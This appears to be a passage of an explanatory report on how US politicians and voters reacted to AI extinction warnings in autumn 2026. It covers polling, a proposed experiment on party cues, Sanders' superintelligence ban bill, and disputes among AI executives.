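YouGov conducted its poll on 18–21 September, after Trump's posts, but the poll doesn't show that the posts caused the difference between the parties. To show that, YouGov would need to have asked the same question shortly before 14 September and found a smaller difference. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the posts from the effects of the All-In episode, Amodei's essay and his television interview, because all four came within four days.

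Researchers could test this roughly with Politico's poll, which began interviewing on 13 September, by comparing Republicans who answered that day with those who answered later. But they would have only one day of earlier answers, and people who respond to a survey immediately may differ from people who respond on the fourth day. An experiment would be better. Researchers could show Coxon's warning to a large group of Republicans, add Trump's "hoax" post for a random half, and ask everyone the same questions. If the half who saw the post were less worried, that would be evidence of a party cue, but it wouldn't show how many voters had noticed the real post.

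This one episode is enough to show that extinction warnings circulate beyond obscure forums, since Anthropic's chief executive endorsed one and the president responded. But Coxon's thread is famous because it was unusual. Leike and Sharma also resigned with warnings, and neither set off a comparable political fight, so anyone who studied only September 2026 would greatly overestimate how often a researcher's post has this effect.

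### Politicians who don't fit the pattern

Politicians within each party were less united than Trump's posts implied. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", according to paddo, although he had earlier made a version of the claim that Big Tech uses extinction talk as a distraction. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, had signed the petition to prohibit superintelligence the year before. Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, which makes him an unlikely participant in a Democratic plot. Altman talks regularly to politicians of both parties, and he had met Trump at the Republicans' midterm convention in Dallas days before the posts.

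On the left, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator who votes with the Democrats, wanted much more than Amodei did. He was already drafting a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned, so the thread can't have prompted the bill. Sanders and the Democratic congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI.

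Not all Democrats would go that far. Newsom vetoed a much milder bill on catastrophic risks in 2024. Trump's phrase "SICK conspiracy" groups Sanders, who wants to stop the companies, with Amodei, who runs one and wants to continue at a safer speed.

Campaign spending may push the parties further apart. According to Basu, Sacks has endorsed an operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher regulation. A Republican who privately agrees with Cruz about the thread now has a reason to keep quiet, whatever Republican voters think.

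### After the midterms

The warnings continued after the vote on 3 November, when an operation for election season should have faded. A week later the forecasters behind *AI 2027* called for a pause, and Casar described a ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. Supporters of the psyop theory could reply that the campaign had moved on to influencing new legislation, but then the election would not explain the warnings.

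Amodei published a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for AI laws. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how companies train and test their models and whether they are willing, or legally obliged, to hold a dangerous one back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. Someone who accepts this can take the warnings seriously without believing in any particular p(doom).

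The executives who had agreed in September were soon quarrelling. On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think they should in many cases. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued for keeping humans in charge. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. This public argument over who is more loyal to humanity looks more like competition between companies than a coordinated campaign, though it does not rule one out.

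In early December, Sanders again called in the Senate for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026). He spoke a month after the last votes his warning could have influenced.
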